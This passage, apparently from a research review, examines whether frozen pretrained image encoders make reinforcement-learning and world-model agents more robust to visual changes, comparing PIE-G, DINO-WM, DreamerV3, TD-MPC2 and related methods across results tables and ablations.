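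| Task | PIE-G, easy | Best rival, easy | PIE-G, hard | Best rival, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 587 | 782 (SVEA) | 401 | 393 (SVEA) |
| Walker Stand | 957 | 973 (TLDA) | 852 | 834 (SVEA) |
| Walker Walk | 871 | 873 (TLDA) | 600 | 377 (SVEA) |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 922 | 892 (TLDA) | 786 | 403 (SVEA) |
| Cheetah Run | 287 | 366 (TLDA) | 154 | 105 (SVEA) |
| Finger Spin | 837 | 808 (SVEA) | 762 | 335 (SVEA) |

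Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 55% in the hard setting, which is the mean of six relative gains ranging from 2% on Cartpole Swingup to 127% on Finger Spin. The two smallest gains are well within the variation between training runs. Averaging the returns before calculating the gain gives 593 for PIE-G and 408 for SVEA, a gain of 45%.

In the easy setting, PIE-G clearly lost on Cartpole Swingup and Cheetah Run, and its average over the six tasks was 744, against 748 for SVEA and 753 for TLDA. So a frozen ImageNet encoder helped a lot under severe video backgrounds but gave no overall benefit under mild ones. From the mild backgrounds to the severe ones, PIE-G's average return fell by about a fifth and SVEA's by nearly half. Results with random colours were similar to those in the easy setting. PIE-G had the highest return on three of five tasks, but two of those leads were tiny,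 and it lost on Cartpole Swingup by 88 points.

In Drawer World, a simulated arm opens or closes a drawer while the background texture changes.

| Task and method | Training | Wood | Metal | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, PIE-G | 99% | 59% | 95% | 71% |
| Close, SVEA | 70% | 49% | 69% | 72% |
| Open, PIE-G | 97% | 79% | 97% | 85% |
| Open, SVEA | 75% | 47% | 71% | 37% |

PIE-G's success rate under the new textures was about 24 points higher on average. Some of this lead exists because SVEA had learned both tasks less well to begin with. In the closing task, SVEA had higher retention than PIE-G on all three textures (70%, 99% and 103%, against 60%, 96% and 72%). In the opening task, PIE-G had higher retention on all three, with a wide gap on the blanket texture (88% against 49%).

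The last test used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic streets. Agents trained in one kind of weather and then drove in four others. PIE-G's performance did not drop much in the new weather, while SVEA and TLDA did not adapt.

Yuan and colleagues also gave each encoder two images of a walker in the same pose against different backgrounds and subtracted one normalised feature map from the other. The average difference was 51% smaller for PIE-G than for SVEA, so at least some of the robustness was already present in the features the head received.

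### Which part of PIE-G does the work?

PIE-G differs from its rivals in several ways, and its results depend heavily on which encoder layer supplies the features. On what appears to be the random-colour test, it scored 840, 884 and 845 on Walker Walk with features from the first three groups of layers, but 306 with features from the fourth. On Cheetah Run, its score fell from 369 with the second group to 111 with the fourth. SVEA, which uses no pretraining, scored 760 and 273 on the same tasks under random colours. An ImageNet encoder can therefore do much worse than one with no pretraining if the policy uses features from the wrong layer.

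This helps explain why an earlier system performed poorly. *RRL* (Shah and Kumar, 2021) used the final features of a frozen ResNet-34, 512 numbers for the whole image. It combined these with joint readings and 25 demonstrations to train a simulated five-fingered hand, and the resulting policies often performed nearly as well as an agent given the true state of the world. When Shah and Kumar moved the light, recoloured objects or added a new one, RRL's policies degraded less than those of FERM, which learns its encoder from the task's own images.

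When Yuan and colleagues rebuilt RRL with DrQ-v2 and tested it with the hard video backgrounds, it scored 46 on Walker Walk and 29 on Cheetah Run, compared with PIE-G's 600 and 154. RRL's low scores may reflect weak learning more than a lack of robustness. Shah and Kumar had already tested RRL's encoder on Walker Walk in the plain scene, with a different learning algorithm, and it reached 148 after 500,000 steps. RAD, a small network trained from scratch with augmentation, reached 918.

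Shah and Kumar attributed the weak scores to the gap between photographs and the benchmark's stylised graphics. That can't be the whole explanation, because PIE-G learned well on the same benchmark with a similar network trained on the same photographs. The final features of a ResNet are averages over the whole image, so they lose much of the information about where a leg is, as described earlier. The layer results suggest that a layer's depth also matters, since later layers keep less of the walker's outline.

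Updating the normalization statistics also matters to the method. Suppose one channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and a value of 5 on the walker's leg. Normalization changes the leg's value to 3. If a brighter background then adds 3 to the channel everywhere, the old statistics give the leg a value of 6, which the head may never have received, but a recalculated mean of 5 returns it to 3. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that new scenes mostly shift the average of the features, and this adjustment can remove such a shift. It works less well with a busy video. If the standard deviation also doubles, the leg's value falls to 1.5 and the leg stands out less from its surroundings.

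Yuan and colleagues found that the adjustment raised returns on three tasks with the hardest backgrounds. They call PIE-G's generalization zero-shot because it gets no reward or gradient at test time. Still, its features adapt to the new scene, and part of its advantage over a fully fixed policy might disappear if that policy could adapt in the same way.

The contribution of the random overlay is easiest to judge from Reach Duplo, a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a toy brick. Yuan and colleagues left the overlay out of PIE-G there because it slowed learning, so PIE-G and plain DrQ-v2 had the same learner and the same mild augmentation, which shifts the image by a few pixels.

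| Method | Training | New arm colour | New platform colour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 199 | 122 | 96 | 44 |
| DrQ-v2 | 204 | 29 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| TLDA | 124 | 55 | 89 | 36 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the encoder itself helps. DrQ-v2 and PIE-G performed equally well in training, but when the platform changed colour, DrQ-v2 lost almost all of its return while PIE-G kept 48%. TLDA's augmentation was a partial substitute for the encoder. TLDA kept 72% of its return with the new platform, but its return in training was much lower than PIE-G's.

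Even this comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, since the ResNet also has a different architecture and uses the moving statistics. A ResNet with frozen random weights, the same layer and the same normalization would control for both. Yuan and colleagues tested a frozen random network, but only to compare how fast agents learned, not under a visual shift.

Yuan and colleagues varied the pretraining. On Walker Walk with the hard backgrounds, an encoder trained on ImageNet by contrastive learning, without labels, scored 585 and one trained as part of CLIP scored 615, so class labels are not essential. Larger ResNets made no consistent difference. An encoder trained on the first-person videos of Ego4D scored 441, above SVEA's 377. Yuan and colleagues call the video encoder's results comparable with the earlier state of the art, but on Walker Stand that holds only against a score of 441 for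 SVEA. Their main results give SVEA 834, well above the video encoder's 647.

Fine-tuning the encoder slowed learning sharply and lowered the return under hard backgrounds from 600 to 455 on Walker Walk and from 852 to 771 on Walker Stand. The encoder may have overfit to the training scene as soon as training on the task could change its weights.

### A strong rival without pretraining

Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, asked whether earlier work had compared frozen encoders with a strong enough baseline. Their baseline was a convolutional network of four to six layers, trained on the task itself with random image shifts. They compared it with the frozen encoders MVP, R3M and PVR. PVR is a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet by contrastive learning and combines features from several layers.

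In the training scenes, the small network performed about as well as the frozen encoders on most of the eight robot-arm tasks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and was competitive with them on five DMControl tasks with DrQ-v2. No frozen encoder was best on every task. The DrQ-v2 comparison was slightly uneven because only the small network trained with shifted images.

Hansen and colleagues then changed the colours or added the easy video backgrounds. MVP and R3M were no more robust than the small network. PVR did better, and its pretraining had included colour jitter, meaning random changes to the colours of the photographs. But the small network with colour jitter of its own beat the frozen encoders by a large margin. They plotted the reinforcement learning results without listing them, and gave exact scores only for policies that learned by behaviour cloning:

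| Encoder (behaviour cloning) | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with colour jitter | 53.1 | 33.0 |
| From scratch, with random overlay | 39.3 | 46.6 |
| Best frozen encoder | 37.2 | 9.2 |

These are returns on a normalised scale. Each augmentation worked best against the shift it resembles, jitter against new colours and overlay against videos. This slightly weakens the case for training from scratch, since an engineer doesn't always know what will change. But each augmentation beat the best frozen encoder on both tests, even when it didn't match the shift.

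The result conflicts with PIE-G less than it seems to, because the two studies have limited overlap. Hansen and colleagues tested the easy video setting, where PIE-G also had no average advantage over SVEA. They also used each encoder as its inventors had proposed, without PIE-G's early layer and moving statistics.

Hansen and colleagues found that adding colour jitter while training the head on top of a frozen encoder was ineffective, yet PIE-G's main results rely on a similar step. Perhaps a head can learn to discount a disturbance in early features, which are still tied to places in the image, but not in final features, where the disturbance has mixed with the other information. None of these studies tested this directly.

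Freezing the encoder saved time with PPO but not with DrQ-v2. With DrQ-v2, the fastest frozen encoder took 13.0 seconds per thousand frames and the small network took 10.2, because the agent must run the large encoder on each new image. With PPO, the frozen encoder took 11.9 seconds per iteration and the small network took 19.4.

### How far to trust the rankings

In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how noisy reinforcement learning is. They froze 14 encoders and trained policies on 21 simulated manipulation tasks, without any visual shift. With reinforcement learning, CLIP was among the best encoders on the Meta-World tasks but the worst on the Robosuite tasks. PixPro, which learns features for small regions of an image, was second to last on Meta-World and near the top on Robosuite.

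Some of the differences between encoders were due to chance. When Hu and colleagues repeated the Meta-World experiment with six different random seeds and changed nothing else, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points. CLIP had beaten MoCo v3 by about 20 points in the first run, but they estimated only a 40–60% probability that CLIP was really better.

The ranking also changed with the learning method. R3M was the best encoder overall for behaviour cloning. A third method also uses the encoder to compute the reward, which is higher when the features of the agent's images resemble those of an expert's demonstration. R3M was second to last there, with a success rate of 25%, and a masked autoencoder scored close to zero. For behaviour cloning in a simulated kitchen, encoders tended to do better when a linear layer could accurately predict object and joint positions from their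 features (the correlation between the layer's error and success was −0.78). For the feature-based reward, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours predicted success much better, with a correlation of 0.91.

A ranking from imitation learning is a poor basis for choosing an encoder for reinforcement learning, and small differences in reinforcement learning scores deserve little weight. PIE-G's gain of 427 points on Finger Spin, with standard deviations below 60, is too large to be explained by variation between runs, but its 8-point gain on Cartpole Swingup is too small to be evidence of an improvement. Retention is even less reliable, because the scores in both the training scene and the changed scene vary from run to run.

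### The same learner for every method

PIE-G builds on DrQ-v2, while SVEA builds on a different algorithm, so a difference in their results could come from the encoder or the learning algorithm. *RL-ViGen* (2023) reduced this problem by running eight methods in one framework, with five seeds each. PIE-G was the only one of the eight with an ImageNet encoder in these runs. PIE-G's lead author also led the benchmark, though PIE-G lost several of the tests.

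When colours, textures and lighting changed, PIE-G did best at indoor navigation in simulated rooms made from 3D scans of real ones. It also did best on tasks with a five-fingered hand, particularly at the hard level, and was slightly ahead in table-top manipulation. On walking robots, the methods designed for generalization performed similarly, with SVEA leading at the easy level.

PIE-G did worse in CARLA, which seems at odds with its original success there. The best method was SRM, which trains from scratch and deletes random bands of spatial frequencies from the training images, so that the policy can't rely only on fine detail or only on broad patches of light. The original test didn't include SRM, and the new test included very dark scenes. The proposed explanation is that ImageNet photographs contain a lot of fine detail, so they prepare an encoder badly for a dark street, where little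 detail is visible. This is plausible, but no experiment tested it by varying the detail in the pretraining images.

The encoder failed under some other changes. PIE-G was one of the two best methods after a small change of camera angle, but after a large one, nearly every method failed except SGQN, which trains the agent to concentrate on the pixels that matter most to its decisions. No method did well when the driving scenes in CARLA changed from motorways to tunnels and roundabouts, but that changes the task as well as its appearance.

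### From simulation to a real robot

Simulated video backgrounds stand in for the shift that roboticists care about most, from a simulator to a real workshop. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *ONE PHASE IS ENOUGH*, trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a real arm with a wrist camera. In their system, DRIFT, a trainable layer pools the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and a head trained with PPO takes the pooled tokens as input.

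Freezing the encoder made the training practical. Besides the usual savings, it let the computer calculate each image's features once and reuse them in up to four rounds of updates. Marangola and colleagues could therefore use fast, less realistic graphics and give the agent far more practice per hour. They also varied the lighting, table textures and camera position in simulation, and replaced the background with about 27,000 natural images. DRIFT's robustness therefore comes from both the frozen encoder and the highly varied training images.

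In the usual alternative, a teacher first learns from the simulator's exact object positions, and a student that sees only images then learns to copy the teacher. Marangola and colleagues gave the student the same architecture and computing budget as DRIFT, and trained one version with the encoder frozen and another with it unfrozen.

| Task | Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
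|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | DRIFT, frozen | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| | Student, frozen | 78.5% | 23.3% |
| | Student, unfrozen | 74.6% | 6.7% |
| Push a T-shaped block | DRIFT, frozen | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| | Student, frozen | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| | Student, unfrozen | 92.1% | 16.7% |

The two frozen policies, DRIFT and the student, share an encoder and differ by only a few points in simulation, yet DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often on the real robot. How the head learns can therefore matter as much for robustness as the features it receives. On a simpler task, lifting a cube, both policies reached 100%. With four objects absent from training, DRIFT averaged 88.8% and the student 50.0%.

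The evidence on unfreezing is weaker. In 30 real-world trials per task, the frozen student inserted the peg seven times and the unfrozen student twice. The frozen student pushed the block into place nine times and the unfrozen student five times. Both differences favour freezing, but they are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, and the unfrozen student trains more slowly, so it gets less practice on the same training budget. For reinforcement learning, Marangola and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen encoders only on training speed. They also trained no encoder from scratch, so their results don't show whether a small network with the same visual variety would have matched DINOv3, as Hansen and colleagues' results suggest it might.

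Separate robustness tests in simulation varied the mass and size of objects, the starting positions, the viewpoint and the forces on the arm, but not the background or lighting. DRIFT's success rate fell by 14% under these changes, and the frozen student's fell by about 42%. Much of DRIFT's advantage on the real robot could therefore come from handling unfamiliar positions and forces better, and less of it from vision.

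Marangola and colleagues varied the frozen encoder within DRIFT on the peg task. The small DINOv3 transformer had a success rate of 82.2% in simulation and 66.7% on the real robot. A larger convolutional network with DINOv3 training fell from 73.4% to 3.3%, and SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder, fell from 73.2% to 10.0%. The transformer's lead over the other two grew from about nine points in simulation to more than fifty on the real robot, so a frozen encoder that supports good learning in the training scene may still transfer very badly.

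## Do they help agents that plan with a learned world model?

The agents described so far use the encoder's features only to choose the next action and, in training, to estimate its value. An agent with a learned world model also uses them to predict what will happen next and how much reward will follow. A new background can therefore disturb both the features and the predictions that start from them.

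### Where the encoder sits

As before, $z_t = \phi(o_t)$ stands for the features at time $t$. A world model turns them into a latent state $\ell_t = e(z_t)$, usually a shorter list of numbers, and learns a function $d$ that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action:

$$\hat\ell_{t+1} = d(\ell_t, a_t)$$

By feeding each prediction back into $d$, the agent can estimate where a whole sequence of actions would lead without taking another image.

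In DreamerV3, the latent state includes a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The model learns to predict the next latent state and the reward, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the image. An actor and a critic then train on imagined sequences, typically 15 steps long. The model generates these sequences only during training. When the agent acts, the actor chooses each action using only the current latent state.

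TD-MPC2 learns to predict latent states, rewards and long-run value without a decoder, and it plans while it acts. At each step it uses the model to evaluate hundreds of action sequences, typically three steps long, and carries out the first action of a promising one. In both systems the encoder is normally a small convolutional network trained with the rest of the agent, so using a pretrained encoder means replacing it.

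Zhou, Pan and colleagues designed DINO-WM around a frozen DINOv2. Its latent state is the full set of patch tokens, 196 patches with 384 numbers each, and a transformer learns from recorded sequences to predict the next set. It needs no reward, because the user specifies the task with a picture of the goal. The planner samples action sequences, predicts the features each would lead to, keeps the sequences whose final features are closest to those of the goal picture, and samples new ones around them. In the *JEPA-Bisim* tests (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), the planner used a five-step horizon and replanned after each action.

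### How an error can grow

Suppose a new background moves the latent state from $\ell$ to $\ell + \delta$. If the dynamics model $d$ multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most $L$ at each step, then after $k$ imagined steps the distance is at most $L^k \lVert\delta\rVert$. With $L = 1.2$, the error can grow by a factor of 1.7 over three steps and 2.5 over five. With $L = 0.8$, it shrinks to about half its original size or less over three steps and about a third or less over five. Training makes $d$ accurate for latent states from the training scene but does little to limit $L$ elsewhere.

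Replanning limits this growth because the planner starts again from a new image after every action. DreamerV3 does not plan at test time, but an error can persist in its memory. DINO-WM has some protection if the goal image shows the same new background. The displacement then appears in both the prediction and the goal, and cancels if the predictor carries it forward unchanged. The plan goes wrong when the unfamiliar features change the motion the model predicts.

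Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that this compounding makes world-model agents structurally more fragile than model-free ones. Their remedy, also called VIGOR, uses no pretrained encoder. It blends the random overlay described earlier into half the images in each training batch. From a blended image, the model must predict the later latent states that the encoder produces from the unblended images. A second loss pulls together the encodings of a blended and an unblended version of the same frame.

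The agents were trained in plain scenes and tested under seven kinds of visual shift, with ten seeds. The table gives their average return under shift.

| Method | DMControl | Robosuite (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 (model-free) | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| SRM (model-free, with augmentation) | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

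TD-MPC2 had the lowest average of the eight existing methods tested, which fits the argument that errors compound. But plain DrQ-v2 was only slightly better, and DreamerV3 beat DrQ-v2 on both benchmarks, so a world model isn't always the more fragile choice. An ablation on two Robosuite tasks gives better evidence of compounding. Removing the loss on predictions cut the return to 46% of VIGOR's, while removing the loss on encodings cut it only to 88%. Aligning the features of single frames was not enough in these tasks, because the predictions also had to be stable.

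The comparison did not include PIE-G or any other agent with a pretrained encoder. But it shows that training from scratch with suitable augmentation is a strong baseline for agents that plan with a learned world model, as it was for model-free agents.

### Frozen encoders in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of pretrained encoders in this setting, and the results were unfavorable. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they put 12 frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VIP and VC-1, into DreamerV3. A single trainable linear layer connected each encoder to the world model. They also tried a smaller selection in TD-MPC2. The ten tasks covered simulated bodies, a robot arm with a wrist camera, and a search for objects in a set of rooms. Most results come from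 six training runs per encoder and task, with 200 test episodes each.

In most cases, agents that learned their encoder from scratch needed no more practice than agents with pretrained encoders. They also had the highest average returns in the test conditions, with the clearest lead on the simulated bodies. They used smaller images, 64 or 128 pixels wide, while most of the pretrained encoders received images 224 pixels wide. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did fairly well on both the simulated bodies and the robot arm. But returns on the robot arm were very low for every method, with group averages of at most about 0.06 out of a possible 1, so those results can't be used to rank the methods precisely.

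Schneider and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of all the variations they could generate, such as background colours and body sizes, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The agents had therefore seen many colours before they were tested on new ones.

Schneider and colleagues also pretrained an autoencoder on images from the tasks themselves and froze it. It too did worse than training from scratch, so a mismatch between the pretraining images and the simulator doesn't explain the result. They point instead to reward prediction. They measured how well each world model predicted the future on a separate task, swinging up a pendulum, and compared the errors with the agents' returns in the main experiment. Larger errors in predicted reward correlated with lower returns ($r = -0.66$), but errors in predicted latent states correlated only weakly with returns ($r = -0.22$, which could easily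 be chance). Pretraining objectives don't include reward, so the features may represent reward-relevant details weakly or in a form that is hard to extract.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With one encoder, trained to segment scenes, the agent predicted rewards accurately but earned poor returns. The correlation also doesn't establish causation, since features that omit a limb's position would harm both the reward predictions and the policy.

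With a frozen encoder, DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed the encoder's features instead of the image, so the model had to account for everything in those features, relevant or not. This may also help explain why DreamerV3 gained nothing from pretraining, but it can't be the whole cause, because TD-MPC2 has no decoder and gained nothing either.

Schneider and colleagues also grouped the encoders by type. Vision transformers and encoders with diverse pretraining data did better in the test conditions, while training on captions made no clear difference. On one task, using only the first two thirds of VC-1's layers worked as well as using all of them, but using only the first third made the agent much worse. PIE-G had done best with fairly early features, so the best depth probably depends on the encoder and on how the agent uses its output.

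### Shifts that training never covered

In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) suspected that the 80/20 design had made the test too easy for the baseline. They called a shift "hard" if it changed something that had stayed constant throughout training.

In one study, researchers replaced DreamerV3's encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP and tried each one frozen, partially fine-tuned (only the last quarter of the layers) and fully fine-tuned. The baseline was DreamerV3's own convolutional network, trained from scratch. In one task, a simulated arm with a wrist camera picked up household objects. The easy test used held-out objects and positions, and the hard test added a darker wood texture on the table. In the other task, an agent drove on a motorway in CARLA. It trained in bright, clear weather and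 was tested in cloud, rain and fog, and finally in fog at night.

Jones and colleagues scored each agent on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the theoretical maximum:

$$G_{norm} = \frac{G_{agent} - G_{random}}{G_{max} - G_{random}}$$

In the easy test, the average drop across all agents was only 4.7%, and the agents with pretrained encoders did worse than the baseline, as Schneider and colleagues had found. In the hard tests, the agents with pretrained encoders did better than the baseline. The table shows the fall in normalised return relative to the training conditions.

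| Hard shift | Trained from scratch | Pretrained encoder with the smallest fall |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partially fine-tuned) |
| Driving, weak shift | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Driving, strong shift | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

A fall of more than 100% means the agent did worse than one acting at random. With the new texture, the baseline arm and the arms with fully fine-tuned encoders tended to "look away" from the table. The fully fine-tuned CLIP attended to the target object in the training scene, but its attention spread over the table under the new texture. Jones and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to use details of the old wood grain, which would be shortcut use.

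The right-hand column of the table shows the best of six pretrained configurations, chosen after the results were known, and each configuration had only three seeds. That is enough to establish a collapse from competent to worse than random, but too few to rank the configurations that held up. Partially fine-tuned encoders beat frozen ones in three of four comparisons under the hardest shifts, which is weak evidence for either choice.

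Frozen CLIP was much worse than frozen DINOv2, and in the driving task it had the lowest return of any agent even in the training weather. But the world model received 256 patch tokens from DINOv2 and only the summary token from CLIP, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of its output format. A single vector for the whole image may contain too little information about where the other cars are. With fine-tuning, CLIP did about as well as DINOv2 even though the model still received only the summary token, so training can evidently add the missing information to that token.

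Jones and colleagues then looked for properties that correlated with a high return under the hardest shift. One was the segmentation score, the overlap between an encoder's attention map and the true outlines of objects. Another was nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, measured after the agent's training.

| Property | Correlation, driving | Correlation, table-top |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score | 0.80 | 0.81 |
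| ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Return in the training conditions | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With six pretrained configurations, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the correlations for segmentation are borderline. Fine-tuning also lowers both properties, and the fully fine-tuned encoders were among the worst under the hardest shifts, so the correlations may mostly reflect how much of its pretraining each encoder had lost. That could be why ImageNet accuracy predicts robustness here but has not in comparisons among frozen encoders.

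The two studies agree on learning speed. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between any pair of encoders. Schneider and colleagues had suggested that fixed features slow learning because the agent can't adapt them, but letting the encoder adapt did not speed it up.

### Does the kind of shift explain the disagreement?

Pretrained encoders might help these agents when the training scenes don't vary. Varied scenes can stop a network from relying on the background, which leaves pretraining little to add. But if a table's texture never changes during training, any insensitivity to it has to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

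The results of Jones and colleagues support this account fairly well, because they tested the same trained agents both times. The agents' ranking changed even though each agent's encoder, image size and amount of practice stayed the same. However, the easy test changed which objects appeared and where, not colours or textures, so it differed from the hard test in the kind of change as well as in whether training had covered it. A cleaner experiment, which neither study ran, would train the same agents once with a single table texture and once with many, then test both groups on a new texture.

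*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) provides a third case. Its agents learned to find a named object, such as a bed, in one of five simulated houses, each with a single fixed appearance. The test houses had the same floor plan, object positions and starting points, but new surface materials, lighting, sky, object designs or clutter, none of which had varied during training. The table gives success averaged over the five houses, with five seeds in each. Retention is calculated from the first and third columns.

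| Agent | Training house | New surfaces only | All changes | Retention, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 94% | 59% | 29% | 31% |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92% | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 53% | 37% | 41% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 99% | 75% | 51% | 52% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

(I-JEPA is an encoder that learned to predict the features of hidden image regions.)

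TD-MPC2 gained nothing from frozen encoders when training covered most of the variation, but here it gained 32 points from one. This is consistent with the explanation that the benefit depends on the kind of shift. In the table, TD-MPC2 also did better than PPO with the same DINOv2 features, which is evidence against the idea that planning always magnifies visual errors.

Neither comparison isolates a single cause. The two versions of TD-MPC2 differ in image resolution and number of input frames as well as encoder. PPO and TD-MPC2 differ in how much of the network they train. Srivastava and colleagues state that most of their comparisons between agents are not ablations.

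The success rate of DreamerV3 trained from scratch fell from 77% to 67%. This was the highest retention of any agent, but the ratio is not informative because five of the 25 DreamerV3 runs never learned the training house.

New surfaces hurt performance the most on average, while clutter had almost no effect. Walls and floors fill most of the view, and an agent that always trains in one house may also use them to work out where it is. The effect varied greatly between houses. In one house, no agent succeeded more than 50% of the time with all the changes applied, and DINOv2 with TD-MPC2 ranged from 38% to 50% over three rounds of evaluation.

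When only the goal object's design changed, the success rate of PPO trained from scratch fell from 94% to 58%, while TD-MPC2 stayed at 98% with either encoder. The new design barely altered the overall image, so the amount of visual change was a poor predictor of how much performance would drop.

Srivastava and colleagues list three possible reasons their result differs from that of Schneider and colleagues: the variation during training, the look of the simulated scenes, and the single linear layer between encoder and world model. The linear layer is the least likely, because Schneider and colleagues had tried several nonlinear layers with VC-1 on a handful of tasks and found almost no difference. The look of the scenes remains a serious alternative. The simulated houses, roads and tables resemble photographs much more than DMControl's stylised bodies do, and training from scratch had its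 clearest lead on DMControl.

Pretraining helps with an unfamiliar kind of shift only if the encoder is insensitive to that particular change. Frozen MAE did no better than PPO from scratch in the houses, and MVP and R3M showed no advantage in the model-free tests by Hansen and colleagues. Among the encoders tested in world models, DINOv2 has the best record.

### Planning in DINOv2's own features

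A planner that works directly with DINOv2 features can still fail badly when colours in the scene change. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DINO-WM and tested it on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. DINO-WM succeeded in 94% of the unchanged episodes, but in only 10% when the background colour changed and 18–20% when the agent, block or target marker changed colour.

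These figures probably overstate the effect of appearance. Success was just as low after changes that are not purely visual, such as a new starting angle (12%) or speed (14%) for the agent. The system also reached only 12% of goals taken from a random policy's recordings, even with no change in appearance. The world model may have been generally unreliable outside the expert recordings used for the 94% figure, rather than especially sensitive to colour.

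Toso and colleagues found a smaller but clear weakness. They tested DINO-WM on PointMaze, where a ball must reach a target in a maze, with four new backgrounds and with moving coloured dots. Its success fell by 21.5% on average relative to the original scene. The drop was 40% with the worst background but only 2.5% with the moving dots. DINOv2's patch features varied most along a direction that mainly encoded background and layout. The distance to the goal image counts all these features, whether or not the ball can affect them.

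Their repair, JEPA-Bisim, adds a small trainable network $h$ on top of the frozen features. It reduces each patch from 384 numbers to 32, $w = h(z)$, and the planner then works with $w$. The training signal comes from bisimulation, the idea that two states are equivalent if they lead to equivalent futures. For pairs of recorded states, the network minimises

$$\big(\lVert w - w'\rVert - \gamma \lVert d(w,a) - d(w',a')\rVert\big)^2$$

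so that the distance between two states matches the discounted distance between their predicted successors. Mapping every state to the same point would also make this loss zero. To prevent that, a further term requires the features to keep some variance. It exempts the leading direction, because otherwise the network could meet the requirement by preserving the background.

| Model (PointMaze) | Success, original background | Mean fall under shift |
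|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| DINO-WM, varied backgrounds in training | 82% | 7.8% |
| JEPA-Bisim on DINOv2 | 78% | −3.1% |
| JEPA-Bisim on iBOT | 72% | 0.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim on SimDINOv2 | 40% | 3.0% |
| JEPA-Bisim, encoder from scratch | 68% | 29.4% |

(iBOT and SimDINOv2 are self-supervised encoders related to DINOv2.)

The agent lost about a fifth of its success with DINOv2 but no learned invariance, and more than a quarter with the invariance but no pretraining. With both, it lost nothing, since the negative value in the table is a slight improvement equivalent to about one of the 50 test episodes in each condition and is best read as zero. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds also removed most of its loss, but it still lost 17% and 22% under the two largest background changes.

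The invariance extends to new backgrounds, which is a little surprising because the main experiment trained on only one. The loss therefore never compares the same state against two different backgrounds. Toso and colleagues prove that two states with similar futures have similar planning costs, but the proof assumes that $h$ already preserves the bisimulation distance. Whether $h$ does so for a background absent from training has to be tested by experiment, and PointMaze is a simple task.

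In another Push-T test, with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM lost 47.6% of its success rate on average under the visual shifts, and JEPA-Bisim lost 7.8%. However, JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often in the original scene (36% against 48%). Average success under shift therefore works out at about 33% for JEPA-Bisim and 25% for DINO-WM, a much smaller gap than the one between their relative losses.

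Newer systems predict future features and robot actions together. *DINO-WAM* (2026) does this in DINO's feature space and reports 74.4% success over the seven perturbation factors of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 49.5% for a larger system, Fast-WAM. Both reach 97.6% on the unperturbed tasks, so general competence does not explain the difference. But the systems differ in more than their visual features, and another baseline, Faster-WAM, reached 73.6%, so the result is weak evidence of what the DINO features contribute.

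## Are encoders trained on human or robot video more robust than general image encoders?

A typical ImageNet photograph shows one object in the middle of the frame, while a robot's camera more often records a cluttered worktop partly hidden by a gripper. First-person video of people cooking or tidying looks much more like the robot's view, and it comes from many homes with different backgrounds and lighting. R3M, VIP, MVP and VC-1 are all based on the idea that such images give a policy better features. One might expect those features to be more robust to scene changes as well.

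In most tests under visual shift, encoders trained on human or robot video have not been more robust than general image encoders. In the reinforcement learning tests of Hansen and colleagues, R3M and MVP were no more robust than a small network trained from scratch, and in imitation learning they have done worse than ImageNet encoders. But in 2026 an encoder trained on human video together with hand movements did well on a real robot. The variety of the images and the training objective seem to matter more than how closely the images resemble a robot's view.

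### Fifteen encoders in changed scenes

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in imitation learning, reported in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, five from Franka Kitchen (such as opening a microwave) and five from Meta-World (such as hammering a nail). For each task they trained a two-layer head by behaviour cloning on ten demonstrations. They used three random seeds and two camera angles per task, which made 60 policies per encoder. They tested every policy in its training scene and in ten changed scenes, for a total of 9,000 evaluations in the changed scenes. The changes covered lighting, textures, and the addition of one, three or nine household objects.

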